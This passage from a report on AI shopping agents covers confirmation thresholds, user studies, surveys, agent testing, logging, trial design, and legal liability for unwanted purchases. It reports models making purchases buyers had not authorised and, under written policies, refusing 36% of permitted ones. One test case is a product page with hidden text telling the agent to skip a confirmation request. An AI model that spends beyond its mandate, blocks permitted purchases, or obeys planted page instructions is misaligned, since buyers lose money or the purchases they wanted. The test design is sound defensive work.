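Missing information is another reason for an agent to ask the buyer, and it has little to do with price. In Visa's shopping tests, many agents failed to identify what to ask, such as whether a television had to work for gaming, according to Wahba. To address a similar problem, Shimizu and colleagues had a second, cheaper model read only the shopper's concern and the product information. If the information didn't settle the concern, the model turned the purchase into a confirmation request. This stopped every purchase based on missing or conflicting information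 and produced 181 requests, compared with 657 if the models had asked about every purchase.

The test was easy for the checking model because the researchers had planted the gaps themselves, and they did not try it on live shops. But the idea fits well with a value threshold. If the agent can't tell whether a $30 charger fits the buyer's laptop, it could ask for confirmation, even though at that price the rule only requires giving the buyer a chance to object.

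### Learned limits and written policies

Because people disagree, an agent might do better by learning from each buyer's answers. Shimizu and colleagues report a median accuracy of 79% for this approach after 30 to 40 answers, but always guessing a person's most common answer would have been right 68% of the time on average. When improved versions of the method predicted that someone would allow an automatic purchase, they were right only 63% to 65% of the time. In the other cases, the person had wanted the agent to ask first or not to buy.

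The researchers also turned each person's answers into a short written policy, such as "confirm first when non-returnable", and added it to the models' instructions. They then counted how often the models made automatic purchases that the person had not allowed.

| Model | Unauthorised purchases without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 42% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 17% |
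| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87% | 48% |

All 16 models improved, and these four include the best and worst results with a policy. If a household should get 52 confirmation requests a year, an agent with an 11% failure rate would skip about six of them, and one with a 48% rate would skip 25. Ordinary shopping involves fewer awkward cases, so the real numbers could be lower. But the researchers tested each policy on the same cases they used to create it, which made the test easier.

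The policies also made the models too cautious. The models failed to make 36% of permitted automatic purchases, up from 15%. A supplier that reported only the fall in unauthorised purchases would hide this problem.

The results about people are much less certain than those about models. Fourteen of the 15 participants came from the researchers' professional and academic network. The other was a team member who supplied 270 of the 1,110 answers. All imagined being another shopper, and none spent any money. Overall agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nobody judged the same case twice, so some of the disagreement may come from people who would have answered differently a week later. The finding that a person's limits for clothes don't predict their limits for hotels is based only on the team member's answers.

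### Rules that people set for themselves

Yan tested whether people protect themselves better by making rules in advance. The 113 participants, all US residents who worked outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant for one day. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond what the user had requested. One of the three groups set its own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

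| | Judged every action | Model referred some actions | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time, including set-up | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, the people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who judged everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between them and the middle group was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let the assistant finish most of the necessary actions. The rules did not reliably save time, although they might over a longer period, since people only have to set them once.

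The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group, participants approved 133 when the assistant asked, and 15 ran automatically under "allow". The few "never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered, but also blocked 11 necessary ones.

Unlike "ask", a value threshold settles the procedure for every purchase in advance. Above the threshold, however, the buyer is in the same position as Yan's participants, who approved most of the extras. Yan suggests that rules based on an amount might make it easier to decide in advance, but the study did not include any.

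Participants also departed from their earlier answers. Before the simulated day, they said in a survey whether an assistant should ever take certain actions. When the assistant later asked the rule-setting group about actions they had answered with "never", they approved 24 of 56. They may have had good reasons, such as a lounge pass looking more attractive before a real-sounding trip, but their survey answers were a poor guide to what they did minutes later.

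All three groups felt similarly in control, even though one group blocked far fewer unrequested actions. So a supplier shouldn't judge its threshold by asking customers whether they feel in control.

Yan's result has some weaknesses. Recruitment for the rule-setting group continued after random assignment had ended, though the gap was larger, at 25 points, among participants from the random phase. The people who chose "ask" may differ from those who didn't, so we can't tell from the study why they approved so much. They may also have wanted some of the extras they approved.

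### What people say they would allow

Surveys reach far more people than these experiments, but they mostly ask about a product the respondents have never used. *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 25,590 people in 16 countries by the consultancy Accenture. In it, 74% would let an agent carry out specific tasks such as reordering, 32% would let it choose a purchase for them to approve before payment, and only 9% would let it complete purchases by itself within set limits.

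People were most open to fully autonomous purchasing for recurring services such as insurance and utilities (12.5%), followed by groceries and other routine supplies (8.6%). An insurance premium usually costs more than a grocery order, so people's willingness to delegate evidently depends on more than price. This fits the case for renewing unchanged contracts unless the buyer objects.

Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports that three-quarters of online adults in the US, UK and Canada were uncomfortable with an agent paying by itself, even with spending limits and rules set in advance. The few who accepted some autonomous payments mainly wanted them for routine or cheap purchases, or under strict preset thresholds. This gives some support to treating large and small purchases differently, but Forrester does not report asking whether people would accept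 notice with time to object. Gartner (2026) surveyed 322 US consumers and found that at most 11% would let AI decide on a purchase, even for household supplies.

A survey by the marketing agency Croud (2026) found that 69% of Americans would let AI buy in at least one category, even if only toilet paper, without approving the transaction. The figure therefore doesn't show that they would allow this for purchases in general. Results in Accenture's survey differ just as much between questions. Asked to compare an agent with their best friend, 74% of respondents would trust the agent more to make a purchase for them, about eight times the share who would let it buy autonomously.

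The amounts people would let an agent spend vary just as much. Among likely users in the YouGov survey, 48% would not let an agent spend more than $25 without authorisation. Yet O'Neill (2025), in *The $200 checkout*, reports that the average US consumer would spend up to $223 through an agent. The article, from the payment company Checkout.com, also says that agents always have an approval stage. If respondents assumed this too, they may still have wanted to confirm every purchase.

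Shoppers' predictions about their own behaviour were no more reliable. In the Checkout.com survey, 47% said they were likely to use an agent to buy a Christmas present in 2025. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), by the fraud-prevention company Forter, counts 197 times as many agent orders in this year's Black Friday week as in the 2025 peak season. Even after that growth, the payment processor Stripe recorded only $20 million of agent orders over the long weekend, according to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). That is about 0.05% of everything Stripe processed over the same weekend a year earlier. Very few of the 47% can have bought a present through an agent, perhaps because most had no suitable agent.

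People who use agents buy fairly expensive things with them. The average agent order on Forter's network this season was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Forter does not say how many of these orders the buyer confirmed, so the figure doesn't show that people accept autonomous purchases of that size. Most of the surveys come from companies that advise retailers or sell payment services, so a supplier would learn more from a few months of its own records.

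### Testing the agent without buyers

A supplier should first check in a simulated shop that the agent follows the rule. The most useful cases are close to the boundary or likely to confuse the software. With a threshold of $75, they could include:

- a $70 jacket with $6 delivery, which needs confirmation
- two related $40 orders placed three days apart, where the second needs confirmation
- a $20 ticket that the buyer can't return, which needs confirmation despite its price
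- an $80 order whose confirmation request nobody answers, which must lapse
- a $30 order that the buyer stops one second before the window closes
- a product page with hidden text telling the agent to skip the request

The test has to record what the agent does when it doesn't buy, because an agent that drops a $76 jacket without telling the buyer has failed, even though it spent nothing.

If the agent passes all of 300 independent tests, the supplier can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such cases is below about 1%. For the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the agent would have to pass all of about 3,000 tests. The supplier should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model or its instructions.

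### What to log

Once real buyers use the agent, the supplier needs a record of each planned purchase, including those that never happened:

| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Counted value, refund terms, and the settings in force | Working out which procedure should have applied |
| Procedure the agent used | Finding purchases that skipped a request or notice |
| When the message went out, arrived and was opened, and when the buyer answered | Separating ignored messages from bad decisions |
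| Whether the agent bought, the buyer refused, or the request lapsed | Counting lost purchases as well as completed ones |
| Returns, complaints, and the buyer's later opinion | Estimating how many purchases were unwanted |

The log can usually record a product's category instead of its name. That is enough to compare procedures, and it keeps a list of someone's medicines out of the test data.

These records give four error rates, two for the agent and two for the rule:

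| | Buyer had too little say | Buyer had too many interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent broke the rule | It bought without a required confirmation or notice | It asked for confirmation when the rule called for objection |
| Agent followed the rule | An unwanted purchase went through | A wanted purchase lapsed or came too late |

The problem in the first row needs better software, and the one in the second needs a different threshold or better messages. Raising the threshold would not stop an agent from ignoring it.

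To find unwanted purchases, the supplier can ask buyers "Did you want this?" a few days after delivery. Asking while the objection window is open would give buyers a second notice and distort the result. The supplier should also ask about requests that lapsed without a reply, because buyers did not want some of those purchases, and in those cases their silence did no harm.

### A trial of two thresholds

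The supplier could then randomly assign each household a threshold of $30 or $100. This is better than switching the procedure from order to order, because buyers need to know what to expect and approval fatigue builds up over many requests.

Only orders between the two thresholds get different treatment. The example household places 260 orders a year, and 64 of them fall in this range, or 16 in three months. If buyers read messages and spot mistakes as often as the cost model assumes, 28% of unwanted purchases get through under objection and 8% under confirmation.

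| Share of purchases that are unwanted | Unwanted purchases that go through under objection | Under confirmation | Independent orders needed per group | Households needed per group for three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4% of orders | 0.4% of orders | 1,400 | 150 |
| 2% | 0.56% | 0.16% | 3,500 | 380 |
| 1% | 0.28% | 0.08% | 7,000 | 770 |

These sample sizes give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The last column is higher than simple division would give because orders from the same household tend to resemble each other, with an assumed correlation of 0.05. If only 60% of buyers answer the follow-up question, about 640 households are needed instead of 380. Buyers who ignore that question probably also ignore notices, so returns and complaints remain important as a second measure.

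A small pilot would be misleading. With 25 households in each group for one month, about 133 orders per group would fall between the $30 and $100 thresholds. At a 2% rate of unwanted purchases, the supplier should expect fewer than one of them to go through in either group. But unread confirmation requests would hold up about 26 wanted purchases in the $30 group and none in the $100 group. The $100 threshold would look clearly better because the unwanted purchases it lets through are too rare to show up in a pilot of this size.

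The supplier also needs groups that use a single procedure for all refundable purchases, because comparing two thresholds doesn't show whether splitting purchases by value is worthwhile. At the 2% rate, comparing a $75 threshold with confirmation for all refundable purchases would take about 240 households per group for three months. Comparing it with objection for all of them would take at least 510 per group, because the household has only about ten orders above $75 in that time.

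Amazon would be well placed to run a similar test. ConsumerAffairs reports that its assistant can already buy a product when the price falls to a level the customer has set, and that the customer then has 24 hours to cancel. Amazon could instead notify half of these customers before ordering and ask the other half to confirm purchases above a certain price.

On Forter's network, 46% of agent orders over the past 90 days cost between $50 and $200, and 28% cost more than $200. In the example household, only 11% of orders cost more than $100. A supplier whose customers resemble Forter's could therefore learn more from a test with fewer households, but those customers would also get far more confirmation requests at a $75 threshold.

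The supplier should decide before the trial which result would make it change the default. It should measure how much money buyers lose as well as how many mistakes occur. Sales are a poor criterion, because the group with the higher threshold will probably buy more even if its members are worse off.

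## Who bears the loss when an unwanted purchase goes through

Testing can make unwanted purchases rarer, but some will still go through, and someone has to pay for them. Two orders illustrate the problem, both from a buyer with a threshold of $100:

- **$80 of printer ink, after silence.** The buyer told the agent which printer they own and asked for new cartridges. The agent chose some that don't fit. The notice reached the buyer's phone, but the buyer didn't open it, and the agent placed the order when the objection window closed.
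- **An $800 hotel room, after a yes.** The buyer asked for 14 to 21 May. The agent picked a non-refundable room for 7 to 14 May and showed those dates in its confirmation request. The buyer approved it without noticing the mistake.

In both purchases, the agent made the mistake and the seller supplied exactly what the agent ordered. An EU buyer can return the ink and lose only the postage, but has no right to withdraw from the hotel booking and could lose the full $800.

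### When the contract binds the buyer

In 2023, the European Law Institute took the view that a buyer would be bound by both contracts unless national rules on mistake undid them. It treated a decision nobody had anticipated as a defect in the agent, which gave the buyer a claim against the agent's supplier. The Institute acknowledged that this claim might be hard for buyers to pursue. One difficulty is that the EU's 2019 directive on digital services lets a buyer demand a working service, a lower price or an end to the contract, but leaves compensation to national law. A partial refund of a $20 subscription would cover little of an $800 loss.

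The 2025 model rules moved some of the risk away from the buyer. Article 22 limits attribution if the agent's behaviour deviates from reasonable expectations. The European Law Institute describes this limit as a safeguard against malfunction and overreach. In such cases, a buyer could dispute the contract with the seller instead of paying first and pursuing the supplier afterwards.

"Unexpected" is hard to define. Two leaders of that project have since drafted *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026). The working draft, which the Institute has not adopted, distinguishes "unexpected" actions from merely "unwanted" ones. If the agent had ordered the right ink a day after the buyer bought some in town, the order would be unwanted but expected, and the buyer would have to pay.

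Under the draft's three tests, an action can be unexpected because it falls outside the purposes set in the contract, because the parties could not reasonably have expected it, or because it deviates from the user's own parameters. Buying the wrong ink meets the third test because the buyer had specified the printer. It probably doesn't meet the first, because the agent was meant to buy ink.

The test of reasonable expectations, which is closest to Article 22, could give the least protection to users of the least reliable agents. AI models failed over 40% of the runs in Visa's shopping tests. If everyone knows that agents often choose the wrong product, a seller can argue that the wrong cartridges were to be expected. Courts could avoid this result by asking what a buyer is entitled to expect from an agent, rather than how agents usually perform.

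The hotel is a harder case for the buyer. The agent ignored the dates it was given, but the buyer then approved a request that accurately showed the wrong dates, so it is hard to call the booking unexpected. Article 22 therefore probably helps a buyer who did not object more than one who confirmed the purchase.

Under three of the draft's four options for allocating the risk, a user who doesn't want to be bound by an unexpected action must notify the other party promptly. The same duty would be sensible for consumers, provided the time limit runs from when they discover the mistake. Without it, a buyer with an unwanted hotel booking could wait and dispute it only if room rates fell.

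### Fairness to sellers

Sophia Tang's objection that the model rules might be unfair to traders is strongest for the hotel. It has kept a room free for a week in May and perhaps turned other guests away, and it cannot see what the buyer told the agent. If the buyer could cancel because of a fault in software that the hotel didn't choose, the hotel would bear the loss. Some sellers would probably respond by refusing to sell through agents.

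One reply is that the agent's supplier should bear the loss instead. The model rules also cover suppliers' liability to third parties, so a seller that loses a sale might be able to recover its loss from the supplier. Participants in the Institute's webinar discussed suppliers as the "best risk avoiders". This seems right for mistakes in reading dates, because the supplier can correct such a fault for all its customers and a hotel can't correct it at all.

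The law can also protect sellers who had no reason to suspect a mistake. Article 7 of UNCITRAL's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting attributes an automated system's actions to the person using it, even if the outcome was unexpected. Article 8, which countries can leave out, prevents the seller from relying on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it.

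The hotel received an ordinary booking and could keep the $800. A shop that received an order for 400 cartridges from a household that normally buys four might have to check. According to UNCITRAL's guide to the law, Article 8 covers programming errors and interference by third parties, which seems to include hidden instructions on a web page. But the parties can agree to exclude Article 8, so a seller could try to do so in its standard terms, subject to consumer law.

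The model law determines whose contract it is, but not who ultimately bears the loss. It does not affect any claim the buyer has against the agent's supplier.

### Contract law in the United States

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. *Anumati* (2026) summarises section 14 of the Act as binding people to contracts their electronic agents form, even when those people don't know about the contracts. A buyer therefore can't escape the contract just because they never opened the notice about the ink.

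Under the Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, an individual can avoid the effect of an error they made "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person" if that agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. They must notify the other party promptly and return what they received without having benefited from it.

This covers someone who types 11 instead of 1 into a shop's automated order form that has no review page. It probably doesn't cover the ink purchase, because the buyer's own agent made the error. It doesn't cover the hotel booking either, because the confirmation request gave the buyer a chance to catch the mistake.

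*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes the rule more broadly, as relief for people who make an error while dealing with an electronic agent that gives them no reasonable way to correct it. On that reading, someone who mistyped an instruction to a purchasing agent might argue that the agent belongs to its supplier, who is "another person". A court would still need a reason to make the shop lose the sale. An objection window might also defeat the argument, because it gives the buyer a chance to correct the error.

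A less noticed part of section 10 could be more useful. If two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. Suppose a shop agreed to reject any order above $100 that lacked a record of the buyer's confirmation, but accepted one anyway. The buyer might then be able to cancel, which would give shops a reason to check for confirmation.

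### Refunds for unauthorised payments

The buyer might also ask the bank for a refund. Under the EU's Payment Services Directive, a bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If a thief used a lost or stolen card, the customer bears at most €50 of the loss, unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. US law limits the customer's loss on a credit card to $50. For a debit card, the limit is $50 if the customer reports the loss within two business days, but can rise to $500 or more after that.

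In both the EU and the US, the bank has to prove that the customer authorised a disputed payment. Under EU law, a record that the card was used is not necessarily enough.

These rules are generous to fraud victims, but they apply only to unauthorised payments. The buyer approved $800 to that hotel, so the payment was authorised even though the dates were wrong. For the ink, the buyer had agreed in advance to payments of up to $100, and the agent stayed within that limit. Consent to a payment generally covers the amount and the payee, and the bank does not know which printer the buyer owns, so an unwanted purchase within a mandate can count as authorised.

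If the agent had spent $130 on ink, an EU buyer would have a better claim because they never consented to that amount, but a US buyer with a debit card might not. When customers give someone else their card or code, the bank can generally treat that person's payments as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them, even if the person spends more than agreed. Regulators wrote this rule with people in mind, and it is unclear whether it applies to software.

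EU law has one refund right for authorised payments that could help. Customers have eight weeks to reclaim a payment made through the seller if they agreed to it without knowing the exact amount and it was higher than they could reasonably have expected. This might cover ink that cost $300 instead of the usual $80, but not ink that doesn't fit. Busch considers it an open question whether the existing rules on unauthorised payments protect consumers well enough when agents buy for them.

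### Sellers' terms and card disputes

Some sellers assign the loss to the customer in their terms. Futurism's *Damaged Goods* reports that in March 2026 the US retailer Target changed its terms so that purchases by an agent the customer has authorised are "considered transactions authorized by you". ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, reproduces a clause in which Target declines to guarantee that an agent "will act exactly as you intend in all circumstances". Another clause requires customers to review the agent's actions and promptly report any they believe are unauthorised.

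Under Target's terms, a customer whose agent bought the wrong ink would have to pay for it. The terms are milder than they sound because Target still accepts returns and exchanges of such purchases, according to SlashGear's *You Should Remember This Warning When Using An AI Shopping Agent*. The same terms would be much harsher at a hotel that gives no refunds. Walmart and Etsy had no comparable terms when the SlashGear article appeared.

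Massar argues in *Agentic Protocol Fragility* that Target was filling a gap left by agent payment protocols, which lack commercial terms. But a seller's terms bind only the seller and the buyer, so they can't remove a bank's legal duty to refund unauthorised payments or the buyer's claim against the agent's supplier.

Buyers who pay by card can ask their bank for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the seller. According to Mastercard's guidance for developers, standard chargeback rights and dispute processes apply to purchases by agents. Those rights mainly cover payments the customer didn't authorise and goods that never arrive or differ from their description. The ink matched its description and the hotel room was available on the dates booked, so both disputes would probably fail.

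De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Get In, Decide, Prove* that a dispute may depend on what the agent was shown when it decided to buy. Often the only record of this is the agent's own. The researchers assessed 330 online shops and could determine the full price from the published pages of only 18. Signed mandates help prove what the buyer authorised, but they don't prove that the basket matched the request.

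| | $80 ink, after silence | $800 hotel, after a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with the seller | Probably binding, but Article 22 might release the buyer | Probably binding, even with Article 22 |
| Return | In the EU, yes; in the US, usually up to the shop | No |
| Refund from the bank | Unlikely, because the payment was within the limit | Unlikely, because the buyer approved it |
| Claim against the agent's supplier | Fairly strong | Weaker, because the request showed the dates |
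| Most useful evidence | Original request, product page, and delivery of the notice | Original request, and the screen the buyer approved |

The agent's supplier holds most of the evidence about who made the mistake, although it has an interest in the outcome. If the supplier can't produce the original request and the message the agent sent, a court or regulator should presume that the agent made the mistake. Otherwise a supplier could protect itself by keeping poor records.

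### How liability changes the number of requests

Who bears the loss also affects which procedure a supplier prefers. If the buyer bears it after confirming a purchase but the supplier bears it when the buyer simply didn't object, each confirmation request protects the supplier, which can then gain by asking about every $12 box of pods. If the buyer bears the loss in both cases, the supplier saves nothing by asking and loses commission when requests go unanswered, so it gains by asking as little as possible.

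The table uses the cost model from the choice of threshold to estimate the size of these incentives. The values are the same invented ones as before, with 2% of purchases unwanted and a 3% commission for the supplier, and the agent is assumed to have caused all the unwanted purchases. A positive figure means the supplier does better with objection, and a negative one means it does better with confirmation.

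| Who bears the loss | $80 purchase | $800 purchase | Supplier's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, always | +13 cents | +$1.27 | Never ask |
| Supplier after silence, buyer after a yes | −10 cents | −97 cents | Always ask |
| Supplier, always | −3 cents | −33 cents | Always ask |
| Supplier, always, except for the first $10 of each loss | +1 cent | −29 cents | Ask only about the larger purchase |

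Making the supplier pay in every case weakens the incentive to ask too often but doesn't remove it, because each request takes up the buyer's time rather than the supplier's. In the example, having the buyer bear the first $10 of the loss solves the problem. The supplier is then liable for little on a small purchase and prefers to keep the commission, but is liable for enough on a large one to make a request worthwhile.

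The supplier's preferred threshold then comes fairly close to the one that suits the buyer:

| Share of purchases that are unwanted | Best threshold for the buyer | Threshold the supplier would choose |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $30 | $31 |
| 3% | $59 | $44 |
| 2% | $118 | $98 |
| 1% | $12,000 | None |

The close match is partly luck. With a 5% commission and 2% of purchases unwanted, the supplier would never ask, while with no commission it would ask about everything above $20. The buyer's own settings should therefore still determine the procedure, with the legal maximum on the default as a backstop. This allocation of the loss gives the supplier less reason to work against those settings.

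Keeping the supplier liable even after a buyer confirms a purchase also gives it a reason to keep buyers alert. If constant confirmation requests lowered a buyer's chance of spotting a mistake from 90% to 60%, the buyer would approve four times as many unwanted purchases. A supplier that was still liable would have to cover most of the extra losses, while one whose liability ended at confirmation would lose nothing.

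The best allocation is therefore based on who caused the mistake, whether the buyer said yes or nothing:

- **The seller** keeps the sale unless it knew or should have known about the mistake, or skipped a check it had agreed to make.
- **The agent's supplier** compensates the buyer for the agent's mistakes, apart from the first $10 of each loss.
- **The buyer** pays for changes of mind, for their own wrong instructions, and for any extra loss caused by reporting a mistake late.

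An EU buyer who returned the ink would bear the first $10 of the postage. If the shop refused to take the ink back, the supplier would owe $70. The supplier would owe up to $790 for the hotel.

Splitting the hotel loss might seem fairer to the supplier, since the buyer approved the wrong dates, but reducing the supplier's liability whenever a buyer confirms would restore some of its incentive to ask for confirmation too often. The buyer's oversight was also predictable, and only the supplier could have prevented the agent from misreading the dates. If the buyer had typed 7 May by mistake, the record of the original request would show it, and the buyer would bear the loss.

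The cost to suppliers looks manageable if their agents are reasonably reliable. In the example, compensation would average about 17 cents on an $80 purchase made under objection, compared with a commission of $2.40. On an $800 purchase made under confirmation, it would average about 62 cents, compared with a commission of $24. A supplier whose agent made many more mistakes would pay far more, so it would have good reason to fix the agent before letting it buy.
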